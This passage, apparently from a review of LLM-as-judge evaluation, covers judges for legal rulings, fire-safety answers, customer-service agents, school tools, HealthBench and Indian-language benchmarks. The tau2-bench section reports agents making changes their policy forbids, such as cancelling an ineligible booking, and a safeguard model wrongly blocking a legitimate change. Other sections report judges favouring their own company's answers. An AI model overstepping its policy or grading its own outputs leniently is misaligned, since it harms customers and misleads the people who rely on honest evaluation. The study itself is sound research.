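GPT-4o's written comments help explain the gap. According to the answer key, the public body should have asked the bidder to supply missing documents under Article 107(2) of the procurement law. Bielik's ruling relied on Article 107(3), which concerns documents that a bidder may not add later. GPT-4o described the mismatch as "a minor discrepancy" and deducted two points out of 30, whereas the committee found that Bielik had misidentified the core legal issue. Here GPT-4o used the answer key to find the error but gave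 the error far too little weight.

All three rulings also named a panel of three adjudicators in a case that called for one. The answer key covered this error, but none of GPT-4o's comments mentions it.

The prompt may be part of the reason. It listed the maximum points for each criterion but not how many to deduct for a particular error, and it left out the rule that a fundamental error meant failing the examination. The experts' rubric in the *FrontierFinance* study specified deductions and brought the judge much closer to the experts, although that judge was also a newer model.

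Three rulings, one committee and one judge model are too few to estimate how lenient GPT-4o is with legal texts in general. The committee also knew that AI had written the rulings, because the law did not allow a blind test. Its members said this made no difference, since the rulings were so much worse than those of human candidates. Even if knowing made them stricter, that probably does not account for a gap of 51 to 77 points. One member said of GPT-4.1's ruling that "it looks legitimate until you read it carefully", which may also be why GPT-4o overrated it.

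### Short answers about Korean fire rules

GPT-4o did much better when it graded short answers to the Korean fire-safety questions. Members of the public had sent these questions to the National Fire Agency, and officials had replied. Chae and colleagues had GPT-4o answer the questions, then had it mark each answer 1 or 0 against the official reply. Two of the researchers marked the answers independently and agreed closely with each other (kappa 0.88).

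| | People: correct | People: incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Judge: correct | 61.2% | 0.9% |
| Judge: incorrect | 10.8% | 27.1% |

The judge and the people agreed on 88.3% of answers (a kappa of about 0.74). When they disagreed, the judge was nearly always stricter. It tended to treat the official reply as the complete answer, so it rejected some correct answers for being more specific than the reply and others for being less detailed. It was stricter even though the same model had written the answers, and self-preference would have made it more lenient.

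The same judge model was therefore much too generous in Poland and slightly too strict in Korea, with an official answer to compare against in both cases. The tasks probably explain most of the difference. The judge only has to check whether the one or two claims in a short answer match the reference, but to grade a ruling it has to find the faults in a long argument and turn them into points.

The human standard was also easier to match in Korea. The two researchers had no special legal training and relied on the same official replies as GPT-4o, as in the finance study with expert reference answers. The Polish committee, by contrast, could draw on its own experience of what makes a ruling unacceptable. The 88.3% shows that GPT-4o can compare a short answer with an official one much as a careful lay reader would, but not that it can assess legal reasoning.

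### A polite conversation and a forbidden cancellation

Company policies add another difficulty because the judge has to check what an agent did as well as what it wrote. In tau2-bench, an agent serves simulated customers of an airline or a shop. The agent can look up and change records in a database, and a written policy sets out which changes it may make.

*AppSci-Bench* (2026) reuses the airline tasks and explains how the benchmark scores them. The database must end up exactly as the correct actions would have left it, and the agent must have told the customer every required fact. *AppSci-Bench* also records an LLM judge's score for policy compliance, but gives it no weight.

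A company with real customers usually has no list of correct final states, so it may have an LLM judge read the transcripts. Im (2026), in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, tested how well this works on 2,160 conversations (90 tasks × two agent models × four sets of safeguards × three repetitions). GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model from April 2025, judged each conversation twice. It gave the same verdict both times in 98.2% of cases, but agreed with the benchmark's scoring in only 56.2%.

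Even 56.2% agreement with the benchmark overstates how well the judge did. The judge passed 96% of the conversations and the benchmark only 53%. Two raters with these pass rates would agree 53.1% of the time by chance, so kappa is only about 0.07. Of the 1,007 conversations the benchmark marked as failing, the judge passed 929.

The benchmark can also be wrong, so Im and a colleague labelled 120 conversations by hand for whether the agent had handled the request correctly. When the sample is weighted to represent the whole set, the benchmark's scoring matched their labels in 82% of cases and the judge's verdicts matched them in 58%. Calling every conversation a success would have matched them in 57%.

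In 11 of the 120 conversations, the agent made a change that the policy forbade. In one conversation of this type, a customer asks to cancel a reservation that does not qualify. The agent cancels it anyway, the conversation ends pleasantly, and the judge passes it.

The next table shows how three judge models did on the labelled conversations, with and without the full policy in the prompt. A "wrong decision" is one where the agent made a change it should not have made, failed to make one it should have, or made the wrong change.

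| Evaluator | Forbidden changes passed (of 11) | Wrong decisions caught (of 53) | Correct conversations failed (of 55) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 10 | 6 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1-mini with policy | 11 | 7 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 9 | 14 | 4 |
| GPT-4.1 with policy | 10 | 10 | 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 34 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with policy | 0 | 51 | 40 |
| Rule-based check | 0 | 24 | 2 |
| Benchmark's scoring | 0 | 40 | 9 |

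All the judges in the table read complete transcripts. In the main experiment, which shortened long transcripts, GPT-4.1-mini passed all 11 forbidden changes both with and without the policy.

If the 11 cases were independent, a 95% confidence interval for 11 out of 11 would run from about 72% to 100%. They may not be independent, because each task was run 24 times and several cases could come from the same task. The result suggests that GPT-4.1-mini misses most forbidden changes, but it isn't enough to estimate how much better GPT-5.6 Sol is without the policy.

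The rule-based check caught all 11 forbidden changes without using a language model. It compares whether the task called for a change to the database with whether the agent made one. It was certain to catch these 11, because a forbidden change is by definition one made when the task called for none. It caught only 24 of all 53 wrong decisions. In most of those it missed, the task did call for a change, but the agent made the wrong one or made it at the wrong time.

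The check also requires someone to know in advance whether a change is appropriate. Im suggests that companies could specify this for each type of request. That would work for simple questions, such as those about opening hours. But whether an airline may cancel a booking depends on the fare and the timing, so the same request can be valid from one customer and not from another.

### What the policy document changed

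Adding the policy made almost no difference to GPT-4.1-mini or GPT-4.1, which still passed changes it forbade. They may have failed to connect the policy with the events in the transcript, or given more weight to the customer's satisfaction.

GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger model from 2026, did use the policy and caught all 11 forbidden changes. But the policy also made it stricter with good conversations. It failed 40 of the 55 that the human annotators considered correct in every respect, up from 11 without the policy. Its balanced accuracy on these two groups of conversations fell from 72% to 62%, while the rule-based check scored 71%.

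Some of the 40 may reflect a different reading of the policy rather than a mistake. Even after the two annotators met to agree on the criteria, their kappa was only 0.31 on whether an agent had complied with the policy. But they independently agreed on 10 of the 11 forbidden changes.

A judge also needs the facts of the case. In some of Im's runs, GPT-4.1-mini served as a safeguard, checking the agent's changes against the policy before they went through. To keep its prompt short, the software gave it only the first 800 characters of each message, including database results. In one conversation with the shop, the line showing that an order was still pending began at character 950, so the safeguard could not confirm the status and rejected a legitimate change to the order five times. Overall, the safeguards did not significantly reduce forbidden changes.

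### Turning a policy into criteria

A judge can be given only the requirements that apply to the task instead of the whole policy. *CXBench* (2026), a benchmark for customer service in regulated businesses, provides a checklist for each task, with items such as what the agent must disclose or must not promise. The judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, decides on each item separately and must cite the event in the record that supports its decision. A program checks the requirements that do not need interpretation. With this approach, the judge does not have to work out which parts of a long policy matter, but someone has to write the checklists.

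Crews on oil and gas wells write daily reports in a compressed style, where "rih" means "run in hole", or lower equipment into the well. In *LLMs as Judges for Domain-Specific Text* (2025), Benzine, Sengupta and colleagues had models write sentences for these reports from sensor data, and had LLM judges score how well each sentence matched a reference. A reference might give the equipment type and depths of 6,213 and 6,401 feet, while the generated sentence gives 6,250 and 6,350. A general reader can see that the numbers differ, but may not know whether the difference matters or whether two abbreviations refer to the same operation.

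The researchers compared three prompt designs. With the first, the model gave a single score. The second listed eight weighted criteria based on what experts look for, with half the weight on whether the main operation matched. The third used the same criteria, but a separate program did the final calculation.

Judges with about 70 billion parameters or more agreed better with experts when they had the detailed criteria. Small judges lost track of numbers and terminology even with the criteria, and the extra structure amplified their errors. Benzine and colleagues recommend leaving the arithmetic to a program, but this fixes only mistakes in the calculation. When one criterion carries half the weight, a judge that misreads the main operation still gets at least half the score wrong.

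### Too many alarms at MagicSchool

Checklists can also make a judge too strict, because each item is another chance to fail an answer wrongly. Suppose a judge wrongly fails each of ten items 2% of the time, independently. If one failed item fails the whole answer, the judge will reject about 18% of answers that meet all ten.

MagicSchool, a company that makes AI tools for schools, uses LLM judges to look for rare faults in its products' output, such as ignoring a pupil's distress or praising poor work too much. Each judge looks for one kind of fault and sends the answers it flags to human analysts. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) describes how false alarms overwhelmed the analysts. When a second LLM judge re-examined 140,000 flags from six months of use, it confirmed only 6% of them. After a provider upgraded one of the judge models, the share of answers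 that passed the check for factual accuracy fell from 97% to 11% in a day.

The company tested its 21 judges on 2,482 artificial cases designed to be difficult. The judges raised 4,002 flags, of which 24 were right (0.6%). After the team revised them, the judges raised 88 flags on the same cases, of which 43 were right (49%).

The team made three changes:

- Most judges now examine an answer up to three, four or five times, and flag it only if every run finds the fault.
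- Each judge uses whichever model worked best for its task: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 or Claude Haiku 4.5.
- Many of the rubrics now require a fault to be unmistakable or to dominate the answer, instead of letting a single listed item trigger a flag.

Under the old rubric for excessive praise, the judge flagged answers with three or more phrases of strong praise close together. These included warm, useful feedback that praised a pupil's work and then corrected it. The new rubric requires at least five such phrases, and the praise must have visibly pushed out the teaching. The judge already had the company's standard and applied it as written, but the old rule did not express what the company wanted to know, which was whether an answer was bad enough to justify changing the product.

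Rohlfs and colleagues think the rubric changes contributed most, though they did not test each change separately. In an early trial with three of the judges, running each judge three times instead of once cut flags by about 40%, with the rubrics unchanged. The reading-level judge runs only once, and its flag rate still fell from 11.3% to zero after it was given a new rubric and a new model.

Requiring every run to agree reduces false alarms but misses more real faults. If the runs were independent, a judge that wrongly flags a good answer 20% of the time would flag it in all five runs only 0.03% of the time. But a judge that spots a real fault 90% of the time would spot it in all five only 59% of the time. MagicSchool puts answers with split verdicts in a separate, lower-priority list. Rohlfs and colleagues say this approach is acceptable for deciding how to improve a product, but not for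 blocking harmful messages as they occur.

To check that the revised judges still caught serious faults, the team wrote 570 examples of obvious failures, with a separate set for each judge. The judges caught all of them, though before the changes some had missed up to a quarter of their set. The smallest set had only 12 examples, so the true detection rate for that judge could be as low as about 74%. The test did not measure how many ordinary or borderline faults the judges now miss.

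The rise from 0.6% to 49% is also only approximate. The team chose the new settings by their results on the same artificial cases, so the judges may do worse on new ones. People checked all 88 of the later flags by hand, but the team dismissed some of the 4,002 earlier ones by fixed rules and may have thrown out a few real faults. Still, false alarms fell from 3,978 to 45, a drop far too large for these problems to explain.

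Five other judges did not improve enough to use. They checked whether an answer had followed all the instructions in a conversation, including long lists set by the company and by the user. Even their best versions flagged 2% to 21% of test cases, compared with a median of 0.04% for the revised judges. They faced a similar difficulty to the judges on tau2-bench, which had to find the relevant rule in a long document and decide whether the agent had broken it. MagicSchool now thinks it would do better to choose the most important instructions and build a separate judge for each.

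## Medicine: grading by rubric where physicians disagree

Medical researchers also break a judge's task into written criteria, and they have far more expert verdicts to check the judge against than researchers had in the studies of law or dietetics. The main example is HealthBench, which OpenAI released in May 2025. Its judge agrees with physicians about as well as physicians agree with one another, but physicians often disagree, so this is a lower standard than it sounds.

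### How HealthBench turns criteria into a score

HealthBench consists of 5,000 conversations about health, each ending with a message that the candidate model must answer. OpenAI worked with 262 physicians across 60 countries, according to *HealthBench*, Inspect Evals' guide to a ready-to-run version of the test. Pombal and colleagues count 48,562 different grading criteria. About 39% of the criteria concern completeness and 33% accuracy, and the rest cover communication, attention to context and following instructions.

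The scoring works like the library rubric in the first section, and each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points. A criterion with negative points describes a fault, so an answer that "meets" it loses points.

Suppose a parent asks whether a two-year-old with a fever can have aspirin. The candidate model says no and suggests paracetamol, but gives the dose for an adult and doesn't say when to see a doctor. An invented rubric might score this answer as follows:

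| Criterion | Points | Verdict | Counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says not to give aspirin to a young child | +8 | met | +8 |
| Suggests a suitable medicine instead | +5 | met | +5 |
| Lists signs that need urgent care | +7 | not met | 0 |
| Gives an adult dose | −9 | met | −9 |

score = points counted / all positive points = (8 + 5 − 9) / (8 + 5 + 7) = 0.20

If the judge misses the dose, the score rises to 13/20 = 0.65, so one wrong verdict can more than triple the score. An answer that only gave the adult dose would score −0.45. Single answers can score below 0, but a model's average over all conversations cannot.

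### Macro F1 and the check of the judge

OpenAI used its own GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025, as the judge. To check its verdicts, physicians labelled 29,511 cases, each consisting of a conversation, an answer and one criterion. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reports that 186 physicians provided 60,896 labels, usually two per case.

Because 77% of these labels were "met", HealthBench measures agreement by macro F1, which gives the rarer label as much influence as the common one. The calculation starts with an F1 score for each label:

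F1 = 2 × correct uses of the label / (2 × correct uses + wrong uses + missed uses)

macro F1 = (F1 for "met" + F1 for "not met") / 2

Suppose a physician labels 77 of 100 cases "met" and 23 "not met". A judge that labels every case "met" has an F1 of 0.87 for "met" and 0 for "not met", so its macro F1 is 0.44. Another judge mislabels ten cases as "met" and ten as "not met". Its F1 for "met" is also 0.87, but its F1 for "not met" is 0.57, so its macro F1 is 0.72. The two judges agree with the physician on 77% and 80% of cases, so plain agreement barely separates them.

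A judge that guesses at random, but answers "met" as often as the physician does, gets a macro F1 of 0.5. If the judge and the physician use "met" equally often, kappa equals twice the macro F1 minus 1, so a macro F1 of 0.72 corresponds to a kappa of 0.44.

GPT-4.1 reached a macro F1 of 0.709, or a kappa of roughly 0.42. Borgohain and Mariathas report that it agreed with physicians 55% to 75% of the time, the same range as physicians with one another. These percentages are probably macro F1 scores for different groups of cases, because physicians gave unanimous labels in 77.5% of cases overall. *MeditronFO* (2026), a project that trains medical models, calculated a macro F1 of 0.672 for physicians compared with their colleagues on the same cases. By this measure, GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians at least as well as they agreed with one another.

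### What the judge did not have to decide

The check shows that GPT-4.1 can apply criteria that physicians wrote. Judging medical care unaided is much harder. In the aspirin example, the criteria supply the knowledge that aspirin can harm young children, and the points set how much each fault counts, including the wrong dose. GPT-4 had neither criteria nor points when it chose between answers about diet and mental health, and it agreed with the experts less often than they agreed with one another.

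The check also covered only 34 general criteria that recur across many conversations, not the thousands written for single cases. A judge's strictness on the general criteria is a poor guide to its strictness on the others. *MeditronFO* used Google's Gemma-4-31B to grade OpenAI's model gpt-oss-120b and compared its scores with OpenAI's published ones, which GPT-4.1 had assigned. Gemma scored the model 6.4 points lower than GPT-4.1 did on the general criteria but 6.9 points higher on the full benchmark.

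Careful grading also doesn't help when a criterion is wrong. *JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, 2026) adapted 79 HealthBench conversations and about 1,000 criteria for Japan. More than a third of the problems corrected during quality control were faults in the original rubrics. One criterion deducted 8 points for desirable first-aid instructions, and one rubric both awarded 7 points and deducted 10 for advising the user to stop a medicine.

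Other criteria were right only in the country they came from. In a conversation about chest pain, the translated rubric gave 9 points for telling the user to call a Brazilian emergency number. None of 54 answers from 18 models earned these points. After the researchers replaced the number with Japan's 119, 48 of the 54 did. One answer by Claude Opus 5.5 had told the user to call 119, and its overall score rose from 0.51 to 0.84.

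In the conversations that needed no changes, the judge's verdict changed on 17.7% of the reworded criteria. Some of this was noise, because the verdict also changed on 7.3% of the criteria with identical wording. The models' ranking stayed mostly the same, so the ranking alone would not have revealed the faulty criteria.

Rubrics may also require more than physicians normally write. Physicians who answered HealthBench's questions without AI scored 0.13, according to Inspect Evals, while the models of April 2025 scored 0.49. *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026), a Chinese benchmark with 30 criteria per case, found that physicians' answers met about 10 criteria when other physicians graded them. A physician's short answer loses points for everything it omits, even if a patient would find it adequate. Physicians can therefore agree with a judge about which criteria each answer meets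 and still prefer the one with the lower score.

### Where physicians disagree

To find out why physicians disagree, Borgohain and Mariathas first measured how much of the variation in "met" and "not met" labels came from each source. The criterion accounted for 15.8% and the individual physician for 2.4%, so differences in how strict physicians were had little effect. The remaining 81.8% depended on the particular case, and the benchmark's labels for theme and type of criterion did not explain it.

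This 81.8% includes both disagreement between physicians and ordinary differences between answers that meet a criterion and answers that don't, which physicians may agree on completely. The published figures allow a rough separation. Two physicians differ on about 22% of cases, which implies a within-case variance of 0.22 / 2 = 0.11, out of a total of 0.18. Disagreement therefore makes up about 60% of the total variation, and more than 20 of the 81.8 percentage points probably reflect differences between answers that physicians would agree on.

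Cases that physicians would disagree about were hard to predict. The choice of criterion explained only 4% to 7% of the variation in disagreement, and no two medical specialties differed reliably. Given one disputed and one undisputed case, a statistical model that used features such as length and wording would pick out the disputed one about 58% of the time, versus 50% by guessing.

Physicians disagreed most about middling answers and mostly agreed about clearly good and clearly bad ones. Part of this pattern comes from the method, because Borgohain and Mariathas measured an answer's quality by the share of physicians who passed it. If everyone passes an answer, there can be no disagreement about it. A weaker version of the pattern remained when they left each case's own labels out of the quality measure.

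The most useful finding is that the physicians grading the answers disagreed more often when the user had left out information or phrased the question ambiguously, but not detectably more often when the right answer was medically unsettled. In a separate exercise, physicians had sorted some of the conversations by the kind of uncertainty they involved. The graders disagreed in 13.2% of cases with no uncertainty, 13.4% of cases with medical uncertainty, and 28.0% of cases with missing information or ambiguous phrasing. The odds of disagreement in this last group were 2.55 times as high as with no uncertainty.

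If someone asks whether ibuprofen is safe for a headache but doesn't mention pregnancy or other medicines, one physician may pass an answer that gives general advice with a warning, and another may fail it for not asking about them. But if someone asks about a screening test whose benefits are disputed, both physicians can agree that a good answer should mention the dispute.

Missing information may not be the whole cause, because the three groups of conversations could also have differed in their criteria. Missing information explains only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, so most of that variation would remain even if every user gave a full history.

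### What it means to match physicians

When two physicians label a case differently, the judge can match only one of them. If each case had two physicians and they split on 22.5% of cases, even an ideal judge could agree with at most about 89% of their labels, which corresponds to a macro F1 of about 0.85. The practical limit is lower because some pairs of physicians agreed by chance, which no judge could predict.

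Borgohain and Mariathas attribute GPT-4.1's score of 0.709 mainly to disagreement among physicians. The gap between 0.709 and 0.85 suggests that some of its errors may have been avoidable, so a judge can still have room to improve even when it matches physicians as well as they match one another.

The target also depends on whether the judge has to match one physician or a group. Hisada and colleagues tested nine judge configurations, and all of them agreed with the physicians' final labels better than two physicians agreed with each other. The best, Alibaba's open model Qwen3.8-27B, had a kappa of 0.70 with the final labels, compared with 0.51 between physicians. But the final labels came from a review that settled the physicians' disagreements, so these figures do not show that the judges were better than a physician.

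Developers could make the correct grade clearer by adding missing facts to test conversations, except when they are testing whether the model asks for those facts. They could also report results separately for cases where physicians agreed and cases where they disagreed. A verdict that contradicts several unanimous physicians is much stronger evidence of a mistake than a verdict that contradicts one of two physicians who disagreed.

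### Ten physicians and 3,800 German questions

In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (July 2026, revised October 2026), Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues had five language models each answer 3,800 questions with one blank to fill, taken from a German collection of medical flashcards. Ten physicians labelled the answers correct or incorrect, or abstained if they lacked the expertise to decide. All ten graded the answers to 200 of the questions, and at least two graded the answers to each of the others.

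Nine judges then graded the same answers under the same guidelines. Most were small models from 2025 and early 2026, with reasoning switched off or kept low. Both the physicians and the judges saw a reference answer.

| Comparison on the 200 shared questions | Kappa |
|---|---|
| Two physicians with each other | 0.61 |
| One physician with the majority of the other nine | 0.71 |
| Gemini 3 Flash with the majority of all ten | 0.69 |
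| GPT-5.4 Mini with the majority of all ten | 0.62 |
| Gemma 3 4B with the majority of all ten | 0.33 |

The fair comparison for Gemini 3 Flash is the 0.71, and by that measure the model is about level with a physician or slightly below. The confidence intervals overlap, but 200 questions are too few to establish that the two are equal. Combining five judges by majority vote raised kappa by only 0.001, even though the researchers had picked the best combination on these same questions.

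A good judge model with a reference answer can tell about as well as a physician whether a short answer is correct. Philipp and colleagues make clear that this result doesn't extend to longer advice or patient care.

The judges differed more from the physicians in how often they abstained. The typical physician abstained on 2.7% of answers to the easiest questions and 13.7% of answers to the hardest. Seven of the nine judges abstained on at most 0.51% of all answers, and the two that agreed most with the physicians never abstained. The physicians rated difficulty inconsistently, but the contrast is large.

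A judge may be right not to abstain if it can work out the answer itself or rely on the reference. Abstaining more often would help only if the judge abstained on the answers it was likely to get wrong, which the study did not test. But if a hospital sent a physician only the cases marked uncertain, these judges would mark almost none, and they label their mistakes as confidently as their correct verdicts.

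Five of the judges had also written answers. Four of them passed their own answers 8 to 16 percentage points more often than judges from other model families did. The fifth, Qwen3-4B, passed its own 4 points less often. In five of six comparisons, judges also passed answers from another model in their own family 4 to 12 points more often.

These figures may overstate favouritism. The researchers compared the judges' verdicts on the same answers, which rules out differences in quality, but they did not subtract each judge's general leniency. A judge that is too lenient towards every model would seem to favour its own answers. The ratio Pombal and colleagues used avoids this problem.

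### When a company's model grades its own benchmark

OpenAI built HealthBench, uses its own model as the judge and competes on the benchmark. Krithik Vishwanath and colleagues compared general models with specialised clinical tools, and OpenAI's GPT-5 was among the best on HealthBench, where another OpenAI model, GPT-4.1, was the only judge. In the study's published *Peer Review File*, one reviewer called this "epistemic circularity" and argued that models from the same developer may share a style and a standard for good answers, even if no test questions had leaked into training.

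The check against physicians partly answers this concern. GPT-4.1 applied the criteria about as well as a physician, and so did Google's Gemma-4-31B, which reached a macro F1 of 0.698 compared with 0.672 for the physicians. Inspect Evals also tried Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and two small OpenAI models, and found no significant difference between them. The judging therefore doesn't depend on using a judge from OpenAI.

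But this evidence covers only how many mistakes a judge makes. A judge could be as accurate as a physician overall and still make more of its mistakes in favour of its own company's models. GPT-5's overly high scores for its own answers on HealthBench suggest this can happen. Pombal and colleagues found that self-preference was stronger on criteria that carry negative points, where a judge has to notice a fault in its own answer.

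Using another company's judge removes this risk for OpenAI's models, but scores from different judges are not comparable. *MeditronFO* found that Gemma's scores for gpt-oss-120b differed from OpenAI's published ones by 6 to 12 points, depending on the part of the benchmark. A company that changes its judge therefore has to regrade all the models. The new judge also applies the same criteria, so it cannot correct any bias in how OpenAI chose the conversations or in what the rubrics reward.

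Vishwanath and colleagues responded by replacing GPT-4.1 with a majority vote of GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. They also had 12 physicians rate answers to 100 real questions from clinicians, without knowing which system had written each answer. On a scale from 1 to 4, the general models averaged between 3.52 and 3.62, and the two clinical tools averaged 3.17 and 3.24.

The physicians' ratings of single answers agreed only a little better than chance, although most were within one point of each other. Yet all 12 physicians ranked the general models above the clinical tools.

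This supports the study's main finding without relying on OpenAI's benchmark or any model's verdict. The differences among the three general models were not significant, so it does not show which company's model is best. The reviewer still saw some circularity in a panel of leading models grading one another, and wanted the physicians' ratings to be the main evidence.

### A dental coach that no expert has graded

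Some developers use judges before any expert has checked them. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (DeShong, Kannan and colleagues, October 2026) tested judges for an AI coach that gives feedback to dental hygiene students. Five judges scored 1,200 pieces of feedback on seven qualities, including correctness and safety. The researchers wanted to know whether models that a school could run on its own computers would score like two commercial models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol.

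On six of the seven qualities, the study found no detectable difference between how well two of the local judges, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B, agreed with the commercial judges and how well the commercial judges agreed with each other. That standard was low for safety, where the commercial judges' scores had a correlation of only 0.34. The judges also differed widely in how often they found invented facts. For one version of the coach, GPT-6.1 Sol found them in 39% of the responses, while Granite-4.2-30B, a third local judge, found them in 4.5%.

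DeShong and colleagues present the method as a way to discard unsuitable judges before experts spend time on the rest. It did reveal some problems, such as GPT-6.1 Sol rating responses cut off at the length limit as slightly more complete than the others, even though most of them ended in repeated or unrelated text. But Claude Sonnet 5 had written both the training examples and the reference answers, and no dental hygienist had checked them. If a reference answer contains a clinical error, all five judges could reach the same wrong verdict.

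## Indian languages: judges that agree with one another but not with people

Judges can agree with one another because they share the same blind spots, but developers who have no human ratings often take agreement as a sign that the scores are right. If five models from different companies all give an answer a low score, they may have detected the same faults, or they may have made the same mistake because they were trained on similar text in similar ways. The agreement figure is the same in both cases, and only human ratings can show which explanation is correct.

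*The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison for eight Indian languages, using about 171,000 verdicts from 42 judges. Fifteen of the judges were general models, and the researchers made the other 27 by training or prompting three of those models differently. The models ranged from GPT-4 to GPT-5.5, which came out in April 2026.

### Questions and ratings from native speakers

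The study used two existing benchmarks whose questions came from Indian communities rather than being translated from English. For *PARIKSHA* (Watts, Gumma and colleagues, 2024), native speakers wrote 20 questions per language about health, finance and local culture. One Kannada question was why film actors do not become prominent politicians in Karnataka, unlike in neighbouring states. Workers for Karya, a data company that recruits in rural and marginalized communities, then used their phones to rate models' answers.

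Mukherjee and colleagues had three people and five language models each score 1,182 of these answers on the same three criteria. Task quality is whether the answer does what the question asked, linguistic acceptability is whether it reads as correct and natural to a native speaker, and hallucination is whether it contains invented content. The models were GPT-4, DeepSeek-R1, Grok 4, Mistral Large 3 and Llama 3.3 70B.

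The other benchmark is about health. For *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up*, Hamna, Bhat and colleagues (2025) interviewed five Indian health organisations and then paid 15 native speakers to write 810 questions in Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam. Native speakers rated three models' answers for clarity, helpfulness, accuracy and completeness. Two judges, GPT-4o and the Indian model Sarvam-M, gave nearly every answer top marks, while people took off points for missing information, small factual errors and awkward language. The judges' scores correlated with each other at about 0.40 and with people's at about 0.13. Mukherjee and colleagues repeated the test with 14 general models.

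### Three correlations

This table shows the average correlation between pairs of raters on the daily-life benchmark:

| Criterion | Two judges | Two people | A judge and a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.356 | 0.357 | 0.207 |
| Hallucinations | 0.349 | 0.364 | 0.239 |
| Task quality | 0.530 | 0.474 | 0.418 |

On linguistic acceptability, two judges agreed as closely as two people did, but agreement between a judge and a person was only 58% of the level between two people. The first column alone would therefore make the judges look as good as human raters. On task quality, where a rater has constraints to check, the figure was 88%. Finance judges likewise did much better when they had a correct answer to check against.

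The three correlations together allow a rough estimate of how similar the judges' shared view is to the people's. Suppose each rater's scores combine a view common to the group with personal deviations that are independent of everyone else's. The deviations lower all three correlations, and this formula removes their effect:

correlation of shared views = judge–human / √(judge–judge × human–human)

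For linguistic acceptability, this ratio is 0.207 / √(0.356 × 0.357) = 0.58. It is 0.67 for hallucinations and 0.83 for task quality. The ratio would be 1 if the judges agreed only because they all recognized what people recognize, and 0 if they shared only blind spots. All three values fall in between, so both explanations seem partly right.

The pattern held for health, finance and everyday life, but the gap between judge–judge and judge–human correlation varied by language, from 0.227 in Bengali to 0.005 in Telugu. The samples ranged from 300 answers in Hindi to 60 in Odia, so the differences between languages are uncertain. The evidence also comes from only five judges, and the contrast with checkable questions depends on a single criterion.

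On the health benchmark, the average correlation was only 0.180 between two judges and 0.093 between a judge and people. In pairwise comparisons, the judges had a kappa of 0.445 with one another and 0.128 with people. However, the released ratings do not identify the raters and include only about one human score per answer for each criterion, so we cannot calculate how well people agreed with one another. If two people's scores would have correlated at only 0.1, the judges matched people's scores about as well as another person could.

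Mukherjee and colleagues left out the daily-life benchmark's pairwise comparisons because GPT-4's recorded verdicts agreed with people's less often than chance would predict, with a kappa of about −0.19. Watts and colleagues had reported a kappa of 0.49, so the released data probably has the labels A and B swapped.

### The same target for the judge and the person

Every figure in the table compares one rater with another. Comparing the judges with the average of all three people would raise their correlation on task quality from 0.418 to 0.519, above the 0.474 between two people.

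As with the dietitians' combined verdict, the average is an easier target than one person's scores. A standard formula gives the size of the effect for three raters:

0.418 / √((1 + 2 × 0.474) / 3) = 0.418 / 0.806 = 0.519

The whole gain therefore comes from averaging. For a fair comparison, Mukherjee and colleagues left out each of the three people in turn and compared both that person and the judges with the average of the other two.

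He and colleagues used the same approach on software ratings and found that a fair target is not always enough. GPT-4-turbo seemed better than people on the code summaries whose content people disputed most, but the researchers had selected those summaries by the human raters' disagreement alone, which was bound to make the raters look bad. When they put one of the human raters in the judge's place and let the others determine which summaries were disputed, that person also seemed better than the rest.

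### Correlation as an angle

Mukherjee and colleagues express the distance between two lists of scores as an angle. Subtract the average from each list and treat what remains as an arrow, with one coordinate for every answer. The cosine of the angle between two such arrows equals their correlation, so:

angle = arccos |correlation|

A correlation of 1 gives an angle of 0°, a correlation of 0.5 gives 60°, and a correlation of 0 gives 90°. At 0.5, 1 − 0.5² = 75% of the variance in one list is unexplained by the other. The vertical bars mean that the formula ignores the correlation's sign. A judge that ranked every answer backwards would also have an angle of 0°, so readers have to check the correlation itself before interpreting the angle.

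On task quality, the judges were on average 60.7° from the two-person average, and the person left out was 56.4° from it. On linguistic acceptability, the angles were 75.4° and 64.4°, and on hallucinations 73.1° and 63.8°. All the judges did better than chance, which would give nearly 89°. The best judge was closer than the person on task quality, at 55.3°, but no judge was closer than the person on the other two criteria.

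For a single criterion, the angle contains no more information than the correlation. The angles of 75.4° and 64.4° correspond to correlations of 0.25 and 0.43, and the first correlation is again 58% of the second. The geometry is more useful for explaining why training changed the judges' scores so much but their agreement so little.

### A clinic that asks for money

In one health benchmark example from the paper's appendix, a Kannada speaker says that the local public health centre asks patients for money and wants to know how to complain. The judges favoured detailed instructions for filing a complaint. The answer closer to the community's priorities took into account that the patient may fear retaliation and still needs the clinic, and suggested going through a community health worker or complaining as a group.

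A Malayalam-speaking parent asked which department should stitch a nine-year-old's cut forehead to avoid a large scar. The model judges preferred the advice to see a plastic surgeon, while people also cared about whether the family could reach and afford one. An emergency doctor or general surgeon can treat many such cuts. When a Hindi speaker asked about pets and allergies, the judges emphasized special air filters and vacuum cleaners, while people wanted to start with handwashing and fresh air.

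Another question comes from a woman who had a Caesarean six years ago. Her family is urging her to have a second child, and she hopes to give birth vaginally this time. The judges put the possible complications first, but people wanted the answer to begin by reassuring her that many such births go well, then explain the risks in proportion.

These examples suggest that the judges gave medical completeness more weight than people did, much as GPT-4 gave detail more weight than dietitians did. The criterion "helpfulness" did not mention cost, access or reassurance, so each rater had to decide how much these mattered. A more specific criterion might bring the judges' verdicts closer to people's, but the study did not test this. Mukherjee and colleagues chose the examples by hand and say they cannot tell whether the judges failed to detect these concerns or detected them but gave them little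 weight.

The community's preference is also not always the safer standard. A doctor might side with the judges on the birth question, and Hamna and colleagues report that the raters found accuracy hard to assess. Agreement can depend heavily on who provides the ratings, as *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* found for summaries.

### Missing knowledge of culture and language

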